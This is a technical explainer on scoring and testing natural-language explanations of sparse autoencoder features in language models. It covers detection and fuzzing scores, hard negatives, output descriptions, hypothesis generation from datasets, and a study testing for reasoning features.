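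Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs. They recorded feature activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token excerpts, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked it to describe briefly what the excerpts had in common. A scoring model then used the description to make predictions about other excerpts. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active on the sample, so there were no excerpts from which to explain them.

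### Four ways to score an explanation

Bills and colleagues' method of scoring is called simulation. It is expensive, because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of at least $3,600 per 100,000 features. They proposed several cheaper scores, including detection, which costs about $590. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of how well 81 explanations fitted the texts:

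| Score | What the scoring model does | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's activation on every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a text | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text are ones that activate the feature | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the text itself, with and without the explanation | 0.34 |

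Surprisal scoring needs a little more detail. For a text $x$ and an explanation $e$, it computes

$$\log p(x \mid e) - \log p(x \mid e_0)$$

where $e_0$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should make active texts easier to predict and do less for inactive ones. The score is the probability that a random active text benefits more than a random inactive one, so 0.5 is chance.

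An explanation can do well on one score and badly on another. In Paulo and colleagues' work, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only has to notice whether the marked tokens belong to a link. In simulation, it has to work out which parts of the link activate the feature, and the explanation doesn't help with that. Another feature's explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it identified the right kind of verb but was too vague about the contexts.

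Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's judgments, but they are sensitive to how an explanation is worded. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased explanations, detection scores stayed fairly stable. Differences between features accounted for 82% of the variance in detection scores in one language model and 93% in the other, compared with 24% and 27% for fuzzing. Detection is therefore the safer choice if an experimenter can use only one score, although it too depends on the random draw of examples.

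### A worked detection score

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose one explanation of this feature is "the word *stop*" and another is "*stop* after *don't*". The first is too broad and the second too narrow. Here is how they would do on eight invented texts, if the scoring model applied each of them correctly:

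| Text | Feature active? | "The word *stop*" | "*Stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| Please don't stop | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| It won't stop raining | Yes | Hit | Miss |
| She won't stop talking | Yes | Hit | Miss |
| The bus stop is closed | No | False alarm | Correct |
| Stop at the next light | No | False alarm | Correct |
| The soup was cold | No | Correct | Correct |
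| Shares fell on Monday | No | Correct | Correct |

Each explanation gives the right answer for six texts out of eight, so both have a detection accuracy of 0.75. Precision and recall show how they differ:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The broad explanation has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.80. The narrow one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/4, for an F1 score of 0.67.

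The broad explanation scores below 1.0 only because two of the inactive texts contain "stop". Most detection tests use random sentences instead, which would give it a perfect score. Texts like "The bus stop is closed" are hard negatives, which share surface traits with the concept but lack the concept. Delisle and Tan look for such texts automatically by adding up to 50 texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active.

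Using equal numbers of active and inactive texts also makes explanations look more precise than they are. Suppose an explanation matches every active text and 1% of inactive texts. On a balanced test, its precision is 99%. But if the feature is active on only one text in 1,000, the explanation will match about ten inactive texts for every active one, and its precision falls to 9%.

### What the strongest examples leave out

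An explanation based only on a feature's strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, the texts that activated a feature most strongly led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the feature's whole range of activation added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature partly responds to a string of letters. On texts from the whole range, the explanation based on the strongest activations had a detection accuracy of 0.74, and the one based on the whole range had 0.93. Testing the first explanation only on the texts with the strongest activations would not have revealed the problem.

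Sampling more widely gave better scores on average, but it can hide a pattern. For a feature that responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers, an explanation based on the top examples had an accuracy of 0.89. One based on a random sample was a vague description about prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54. Delisle and Tan combine the two approaches by showing the explaining model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. They take the test examples from separate articles, and two language models test each other's explanations.

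Wider sampling can't reveal texts that *should* activate the feature but don't, because the explaining model is shown only examples where the feature is active. Absorption produces such gaps, as with "short". *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) shows a feature whose explanation, about the verb "search" and its variants, got perfect scores, even though the feature doesn't activate on the word "Search" in one of its own example texts. The test was unlikely to catch this gap because it used 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones, and random texts rarely contain the word.

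The remedy is to start from the explanation, have a language model write new texts that fit it, and check whether they activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes this approach as complementary to the standard pipeline. How much the test reveals depends on the criterion for passing. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the explanation passes if the first five have a higher average activation. An explanation could therefore pass even if only one of those five sentences activated the feature. Reporting the share of the five that activate it would be more informative.

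### Input claims and output claims

The explanations so far are input claims, which describe what turns a feature on. An output claim describes what the feature does to the model's output, and it needs different evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is mainly active on text about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. The two descriptions are compatible, because the feature promotes "war" in contexts like trade wars and bidding wars, but neither could be guessed from the other.

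OpenAI had noted the same limitation in 2023. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Under both explanations the neuron is active on the same inputs, so no collection of activating texts can show which is right. An intervention could, because if the first explanation is right, ablating the neuron should make a capital letter less likely on the next word.

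Each kind of claim can fail in its own way:

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Only texts with X activate the feature | The feature is often active on texts without X |
| Texts with X reliably activate the feature | The feature is often inactive on texts with X |
| Amplifying the feature makes the model write about Y | Y increases no more than when the experimenter amplifies random features by a comparable amount |
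| The model relies on the feature to produce Y | Y is just as likely after ablation, on prompts where the feature was active |

The experimenter should replace "often" and "just as likely" with numbers before running the test. Otherwise almost any result can be made to fit.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons as both input claims and output claims. The input claim was that a neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. The output claim was that the neuron mediates the model's use of that concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the input test, and the neurons had little causal effect in the output test.

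### Describing a feature by its output

If explanations based on a feature's activating inputs reveal little about its effect on outputs, one can write the explanation from the outputs instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways. VocabProj multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to compute its final logits, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A language model then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts, and a language model describes the tokens whose logits change most. Both methods require much less computation than searching a large body of text for activating examples.

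To test the descriptions as output claims, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, and matched the strengths by how much each intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities. A judge model then chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, descriptions based on activating texts passed 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. The order was reversed on the input test. Combining all three sources of evidence worked better than any single method on both tests.

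Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the input and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features for which both descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. For another 23, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

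Output descriptions can also help to find a feature's inputs. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features that a public database listed as dead because they never activated on its texts. They then built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were a start marker and a single token. So a feature that looks dead may activate on text that the database doesn't include. However, the method can only describe features whose effects show up as particular words, so a feature that tracks position in a sentence would be hard to describe this way.

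Some features are easier to explain by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma-2-9B write words associated with reputation. Its input explanation had a detection score of only 0.6, probably because the feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. Paulo and colleagues score an output explanation by how much more probability a language model assigns to it when given text generated with the intervention than when given ordinary output. Across features, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. A researcher who discards features with poor input scores may therefore lose some that clearly affect the model's output.

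### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and derive their claims from the weights of the SAE and the language model, without any texts or explaining model. An SAE feature reads from the residual stream through its encoder direction $w_f$ and writes to it through its decoder direction $d_f$. Liu and Deng compare each of these with the vectors that the model itself uses for a token $t$:

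$$\text{in}_f(t) = w_f \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{out}_f(t) = \text{norm}(d_f) \cdot u_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute the token's logit, and "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. A high input score predicts that the token will activate the feature. The output score is essentially VocabProj, and a high value predicts that the feature will promote the token.

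Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. By the output scores, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B qualified, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from nearly zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. By the input scores, Llama had many semantic features in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the model. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same vectors for a token's embedding and its logit, while Llama learns two separate sets. The percentages depend on a cut-off, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they moved it.

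A feature can also matter without promoting any word. Attention compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, and moves more information from the positions that match best. A feature's decoder direction, once written into the residual stream, changes both kinds of vector in the next layer. If $q_f$ and $k_g$ are the contributions of features $f$ and $g$ to an attention head's query and key, then

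$$s_{fg} = \frac{q_f \cdot k_g}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

estimates how strongly a position with feature $f$ attends to one with feature $g$ (where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors). Liu and Deng used these scores to identify features that concentrate a head's attention on a few others, and features that attract attention from many.

They then tested the predictions by ablation. For each semantic feature, they used the prompt on which it was most active and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. By the median in each test, ablating a feature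 that was supposed to direct attention changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as ablating its comparison feature. For features that were supposed to attract attention, the change was 9 to 37 times as large.

These results are strong for claims made without looking at any text, but each feature was tested where it was most active, which is the most favourable case. The logit comparison also measured only the size of the change, not its sign, so it doesn't confirm that a feature *raises* the logit of its top token. In Gemma, the non-semantic features tended to have the larger role in attention, so many of the features that an explanation pipeline would reject as meaningless may play a role there.

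### Hypotheses about a dataset

The same machinery can produce hypotheses about the world instead of a model. Suppose a publisher has thousands of headlines with click rates and wants to know what makes people click. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduce a method called HypotheSAEs for questions like this. It has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, of 1,536 numbers in their experiments.
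2. A TopK SAE, trained on these vectors, learns about 1,000 features. The click rates play no part in its training.
3. A regression predicts the outcome from the feature activations, with an L1 penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The researcher adjusts the penalty until a chosen number of features remains, such as 20.
4. GPT-4o compares texts on which a feature is strongly and weakly active, and names a concept that separates them, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". It proposes three names, and the researchers keep the one that best predicts which texts are which.
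5. A second language model labels new texts for each concept, and another regression tests whether the labels predict the outcome.

The last step tests the concept as written, without the SAE, on texts that were not used to find it, so a badly named feature will usually fail this test.

Movva and colleagues prove a result that connects steps 3 and 4. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the named concept. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, let $S(Z)$ be the difference between the average outcome with and without the feature, ignoring its sign, and define $S(\hat{Z})$ in the same way for the concept. Then

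$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z = 0], \Pr[\hat{Z} = 0])}$$

For example, suppose headlines beat their rivals 70% of the time when a feature is active and 50% of the time otherwise, so $S(Z)$ is 0.20. The feature and the concept each occur in 5% of headlines. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the subtracted term is about 0.11, and the win rates with and without the concept must differ by at least 0.09. If both are 0.75, the term is 0.26, so the lower bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any difference, although the concept may still predict clicks.

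Movva and colleagues tested the method on pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp and speeches from the US Congress. The task was to predict which headline got more clicks, how many stars the reviewer gave, and which party the speaker belonged to. They compared HypotheSAEs with BERTopic, which clusters texts into topics, and with two methods that rely more heavily on language models. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table gives the number that were significant on new texts after correction for multiple tests, followed by how well all 20 together predicted the outcome (AUC for headlines and speeches, variance explained for reviews):

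| | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

HypoGeniC predicted review ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but partly by using hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs found more specific ones, such as mentions of food poisoning or dishonest business practices. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with $11 for HypoGeniC, $70 for NLParam and 19 cents for BERTopic.

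The method also found patterns that earlier research had missed. Economists had already analysed the speeches by counting phrases typical of each party. In a longer run that produced 100 hypotheses, 33 were significant, and 28 of those stayed significant after controlling for those counts.

Significant hypotheses can still be weak or misleading. No single headline concept had an AUC above 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. One of the best predictors of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled Congress when these speeches were given, so the phrase probably reflects who was running the sessions rather than what the party believed. Correlated concepts cause a similar problem with headlines. Upworthy showed each reader a headline at random, but a headline that mentions surprise may differ from its rival in other ways. To show that surprise itself attracts clicks,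 one would have to add it to headlines without changing anything else.

Later work has refined the statistics. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the third step to let researchers look for patterns within groups, such as speeches on one policy area. This helps when a concept predicts opposite outcomes in two groups and the effects cancel in the full dataset. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), an economics paper, combines SAE features with methods for testing many hypotheses at once.

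### Known and unknown concepts

HypotheSAEs did well even though SAEs usually lose to simpler methods at classification and steering. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by the same five researchers, argues that SAEs lost on tasks with known concepts and succeeded on tasks where the concept was unknown. An "unknown" concept can be a familiar one whose link to the outcome is unknown. For example, a researcher may be familiar with surprise but not know that it predicts clicks.

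When the concept is already known, an SAE will probably be worse than a classifier at detecting it and worse than a prompt at steering the model. An SAE computes its code from the model's activations, so the code can't contain more information about the concept than the activations do, and a classifier trained directly on the activations can use all of that information. Developers already train language models to follow instructions, so a prompt often steers them well.

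The researchers' main example of discovery inside a language model is a study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), which used a close relative of SAEs. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", and before the model began the next line, features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active. This suggested that the model was planning the rhyme, and interventions supported that interpretation. The evidence would have been much weaker if the "rabbit" feature had responded to animals in general.

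Peng, Movva and colleagues also argue that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. A feature that is active on only half of the headlines about surprise is a poor classifier, but it can still suggest the concept to a researcher, who can then label every headline for surprise directly. They acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts, such as making a model less sycophantic.

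The argument is convincing for hypotheses about data, though labelling can't recover a concept that the dictionary missed. It is weaker for claims about a language model's internals. A researcher can label headlines for surprise without the SAE, but testing whether the model uses its "rabbit" feature to plan a rhyme requires intervening on that feature's direction, so any error in the direction also makes the test less accurate.

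## How does one choose between rival explanations of the same feature?

To choose between two explanations of a feature, an experimenter needs texts for which the explanations predict different activations. For EleutherAI's "stop" feature, "The bus stop is closed" could distinguish "the word *stop*" from "*stop* after *don't*", because only the first explanation predicts activation there. Both predict activation on texts like "Don't stop now", so even a thousand of those would not help. Ordinary samples of text contain few distinguishing cases, so someone usually has to write or search for them.

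### The "cat" feature

In one task, Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, to find a feature for cats in a Gemma-2-9B dictionary. One candidate had an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats, but it could have been responding to the animal or just to the letters "cat". The agent therefore tried phrases that contain those letters but aren't about the animal. The activation was 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so the agent rejected the candidate and chose another feature.

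These results refute the animal explanation, but they don't prove the letter explanation. The feature might respond to the letters only at the start or end of a word, which "education" would test. A sentence about a kitten would show whether the feature also responds to the animal without the letters. If it does, neither explanation is complete.

To see how much each text should count, one can divide the probability of its result under one explanation by the probability under the other. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and a ratio above 1 favours the letters:

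| Text | Result | Probability if the feature tracks the animal | Probability if it tracks the letters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the word "cat", about a cat | Active | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Twenty such sentences | All active | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| "Copycat killer" | Active | 0.02 | 0.90 | 45 |

The twenty sentences slightly favour the animal explanation, but multiplying the last two ratios gives about 15 to 1 in favour of the letters explanation. It would take 71 sentences about cats to cancel out the evidence from "Copycat killer".

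The answer depends heavily on the 0.02 probability of activation on such compounds under the animal explanation. If that probability were 0.30, the ratio for "Copycat killer" would be only 3, and the combined evidence would be about even. The experimenter should therefore decide how many exceptions each explanation allows before running the test. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the results are independent under each explanation. Testing "copycats" after "copycat" would add little, whereas the kitten sentence tests something new.

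With a running likelihood ratio, experimenters can keep adding texts until one explanation is ahead. Doing this with ordinary significance tests produces too many false positives. If the animal explanation is right and its probabilities are accurate, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 in favor of its rival is at most 1 in 20, however many texts the experimenter tries. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses a general form of this idea to test whether ablating a feature has an effect. The method lets researchers stop at any sample size and limits the share of false discoveries when they test many features at once.

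### Building texts that separate the rivals

A paraphrase keeps the concept and removes the surface trait, the opposite of a hard negative like "Copycat killer". A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one property and are otherwise as similar as possible.

Translations make good minimal pairs for a language feature. In Tan and colleagues' Portuguese task, the agent Kimi K3 wrote a Portuguese sentence about going to the market, and its candidate feature had an activation of 26.33 on it. The activation was 0.00 on the English translation, 1.80 on the Spanish translation and 0.00 on an English sentence about Portugal, so the feature wasn't responding to markets or Portugal as topics, and it hardly responded to Spanish. Claude Opus 5 ran a similar test on a different feature, which had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on its English translation. The agent submitted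 that feature even though the result should have ruled it out.

A hard negative is useful only if it lacks the concept, so someone who hasn't seen the activations should check the label. The two sets of texts should also have similar lengths. Many studies score a text by the feature's highest activation on any token, so a longer text has more chances to score high.

Paraphrases that remove a suspected cue need a control as well, because they also change other wording. The experimenter can write a second paraphrase that changes the text just as much but keeps the cue. If the feature is active on the second paraphrase and inactive on the first, the cue is probably responsible. If it is inactive on both, something else in the original wording mattered.

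Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, automate the search for hard negatives, which are sentences that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. They designed the method because existing explanations tended to be too broad and to overlook that one feature can respond to several unrelated things. Each of their explanations has separate components, and a language model revises it repeatedly in a branching tree of versions. Both the format and the revisions improved the explanations, and the closer negatives exposed biases in existing methods. Separate components also let a test refute part of an explanation. For example, if a feature is thought to respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles, a test can rule out Los Angeles without ruling out Socrates.

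When one explanation is a narrower version of another, texts that fit the narrow one can't separate them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples, chosen to show the strengths of its own explanation method. Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, described one feature as web development instructions, while *SAEExplainer* attributed it to the programming language Dart. Texts about Dart activated the feature strongly, which fits both descriptions. Texts written from Neuronpedia's broader description did not activate it at all, which is evidence against that description. The other feature had been described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it turned out to respond to "Hates" in film titles. One could test the scope of this explanation by trying "Hates" outside a title and "Loves" inside one.

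A broad explanation may also fit several features equally well. McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M and found that about 82% shared their label with another feature, and that the average label applied to about three features. The experimenter can look for texts on which features with the same label activate differently, and use the differences to write more specific explanations.

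### A search for reasoning features

It is harder to test whether a feature represents reasoning than whether it represents cats, because reasoning has no fixed vocabulary. Researchers have often looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out its reasoning, with activations on other text. But chain-of-thought text also contains more phrases like "wait" and "let's break down", so this comparison can just as easily select a feature that responds to those phrases.

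Ma and Sojoudi, with two other colleagues, tested these rival explanations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It does not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
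3. It stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning.

The researchers started with 1,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from ordinary web text. One reasoning dataset contained hard mathematics problems and the other general questions. For each excerpt they recorded a feature's highest activation, then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

$$\text{Cohen's } d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

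The numerator is the difference between the feature's average activations on the two sets, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the highest *d* were the candidates. The study covers 22 configurations, mostly different combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the 14 main ones, which used Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they clearly separated the two kinds of text, as the first criterion requires.

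However, the method mostly selected different features on the two datasets. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 features shared only 11 to 32. One would expect more overlap if the method were finding features for reasoning in general.

To test the second criterion, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or inserting one three-token phrase, and kept the one with the largest effect. They then computed Cohen's *d* again, this time between the texts with and without the insertion, and classified the candidates by the result. These are the shares of candidates in each class:

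| Effect of injection (*d*) | Class | 14 main configurations | 4 Gemma 2 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 23–66% | 1–8% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 14–25% | 29–36% |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 10–55% | 44–57% |

The study's main finding is that a few injected tokens activate 45–90% of candidates in the main configurations, or 43–96% across all 22. These figures combine the first three classes, which makes the result sound stronger than it is because the third class includes quite small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a random text with the injected tokens would have a higher activation than a random text without them 56% of the time at a *d* of 0.2 and 71% of the time at 0.8, compared with 50% for no effect. The comparison texts also had nothing inserted,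 so some of the smaller effects could come from disrupting the text.

Injection didn't always reproduce the activation seen on reasoning text either. In one Gemma 3 configuration, it raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, well below the 144 on reasoning text. The evidence that tokens drive the candidates is therefore strong for many features in Gemma 3 but much weaker in Gemma 2.

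### Counterexamples written by a language model

The researchers next tested up to 20 of the context-dependent features in each configuration. They showed Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and asked what pattern the feature might be detecting. Gemini then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

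A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it found three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations, or the 126 tested in the others, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. For example, one Gemma 3 feature was active on first-person planning in a subtraction problem about stickers, but inactive on a paraphrase that solved the same problem without the first-person narration. It was also strongly active on a text about filtering a colony's water supply that used words like "effectively", "first" and "thoroughly".

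Gemini was given the top tokens before it proposed any hypotheses, which may have made them one-sided. *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that existing explanation methods favour linguistic patterns over meaning. So "first-person planning phrases" may not be the best description of the sticker feature. But the counterexamples are measured activations, so they count against the reasoning explanation even if Gemini's alternative is wrong.

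### The steering test

In a small additional experiment, the researchers steered Gemma-3-12B with the top three candidates from one configuration, each at twice its maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
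| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, which isn't true of the first two features on GPQA. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so lower scores suggest that steering disrupted the model's answers generally.

The result doesn't help choose between the explanations, because adding a large vector to a model's activations can damage its answers whether the vector represents reasoning or the word "wait". The experiment also had no random vector of the same size for comparison. An improvement would have been ambiguous too. As the researchers point out, a feature for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer, without representing reasoning.

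### Why sparsity might favour simple cues

The study also includes a theorem about why an SAE might keep a cue and lose the reasoning that goes with it. It models the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue shared by all reasoning texts. The vector $g$ is the part that varies from one reasoning text to another. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over $k - 1$ directions perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. The dictionary contains exactly the right $k$ directions, so any loss comes from the sparsity penalty.

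Since the directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty acts on each coordinate separately. It moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate and survives with strength $a - \lambda/2$. The rest of the activation consists of many small coordinates, most of which may disappear. The theorem limits how much of their squared length remains on average:

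$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $a = b = 1$ and λ = 0.2. The cue keeps 90% of its strength no matter how many other directions there are. The code keeps about 15% of the varying part's squared length if that part is spread over 100 directions, and about 0.04% if it is spread over 900. A second theorem gives a similar result for TopK SAEs, which can keep at most a fraction of roughly $K \log k / k$.

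Absorption, by contrast, requires one concept to imply another. Here the SAE keeps the cue instead of the reasoning only because the cue takes up fewer directions. But the model assumes that the cue is the only direction reasoning texts share. If they also shared a direction for checking an earlier step, that direction would behave like $v_1$ and the SAE could keep it. So the theorem shows what sparsity would do if reasoning were this scattered, which is an assumption it can't prove. The researchers describe the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

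*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also argues that the design of SAEs biases them towards shallow patterns, such as the ends of sentences, even when the model's activations contain richer structure. If so, failing to find a reasoning feature in a dictionary is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent reasoning.

### Is the definition too strict?

One objection is that almost any feature, even a useful one, would probably fail a search that stops at three counterexamples of each kind and allows up to 50 attempts for each. A feature that behaved correctly on 90% of Gemini's texts would still have about an 89% chance of producing three false positives in 50 attempts.

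However, the searches usually ended much sooner. Of the 153 with a reported number of rounds, 75% took at most two rounds, which allowed up to ten attempts of each kind. The same imperfect feature would have only a 7% chance of producing three false positives in ten attempts, and it would also need three false negatives. Most of the tested features therefore failed much more than 10% of the time. Reporting each feature's failure rate would have shown this without a pass mark.

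Some of the counterexamples are doubtful. One false positive describes how hikers should cross a mountain pass, first along a ridge and then across a glacier. The researchers treat this as non-reasoning text, but a reader could reasonably call it planning. Some paraphrases also seem to have lost the reasoning. One original text narrates how the writer decided which developments in AI to discuss, while its paraphrase only describes the developments. A feature that tracked deliberation should be inactive on the paraphrase.

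The definition is reasonable for the claim that a feature represents reasoning regardless of wording, but too strict for the weaker claim that a feature is active when a model narrates its next step. The researchers don't treat language and reasoning as opposites. A feature for such narration should be labelled as narration rather than reasoning, but it could still be useful, for instance for finding where a model changes its approach in a long answer.

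### Could a group of features pass?

The experiments test features one at a time. The researchers acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many features or stored in a nonlinear form.

In their own model, a group of features could identify reasoning even though no single feature does. With 900 directions and $b = 1$, a typical coordinate of the varying part is about 0.03, and its sign changes from text to text, so no one coordinate is a reliable sign of reasoning. But the combined length of all 900 is always close to 1. A detector that measured this length would work well if other texts had little activity in those directions.

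Such a detector might still fail on the SAE's code, because the features would lose almost all of the information present in the model's activations. With λ = 0.2, the penalty removes every coordinate smaller than 0.1, which leaves an average of only two or three of the 900.

Counting a group of features as active whenever any member is active would miss fewer paraphrases, but it would also collect every member's false positives. If each of ten features activated independently on 5% of non-reasoning texts, the group would activate on about 40% of them. A better approach is to train one classifier on many features and another directly on the model's activations, then test both on new paraphrases and hard negatives. If only the classifier trained on activations passes, the SAE has probably lost the information. If both fail, the layer may not represent reasoning in a form that such classifiers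 can detect. The training data would also need paraphrases and hard negatives, or the classifiers could learn the same cues as the single features.

### When to report several explanations

Sometimes more than one explanation is correct. A feature can respond to two unrelated things, and the report should then list both with separate test results for each. A feature can also respond to one thing when strongly active and to something broader when weakly active, like the "buffer" feature that was partly about the letters "buff". One explanation may also describe what activates the feature while another describes how it affects the model's output, and both can be right.

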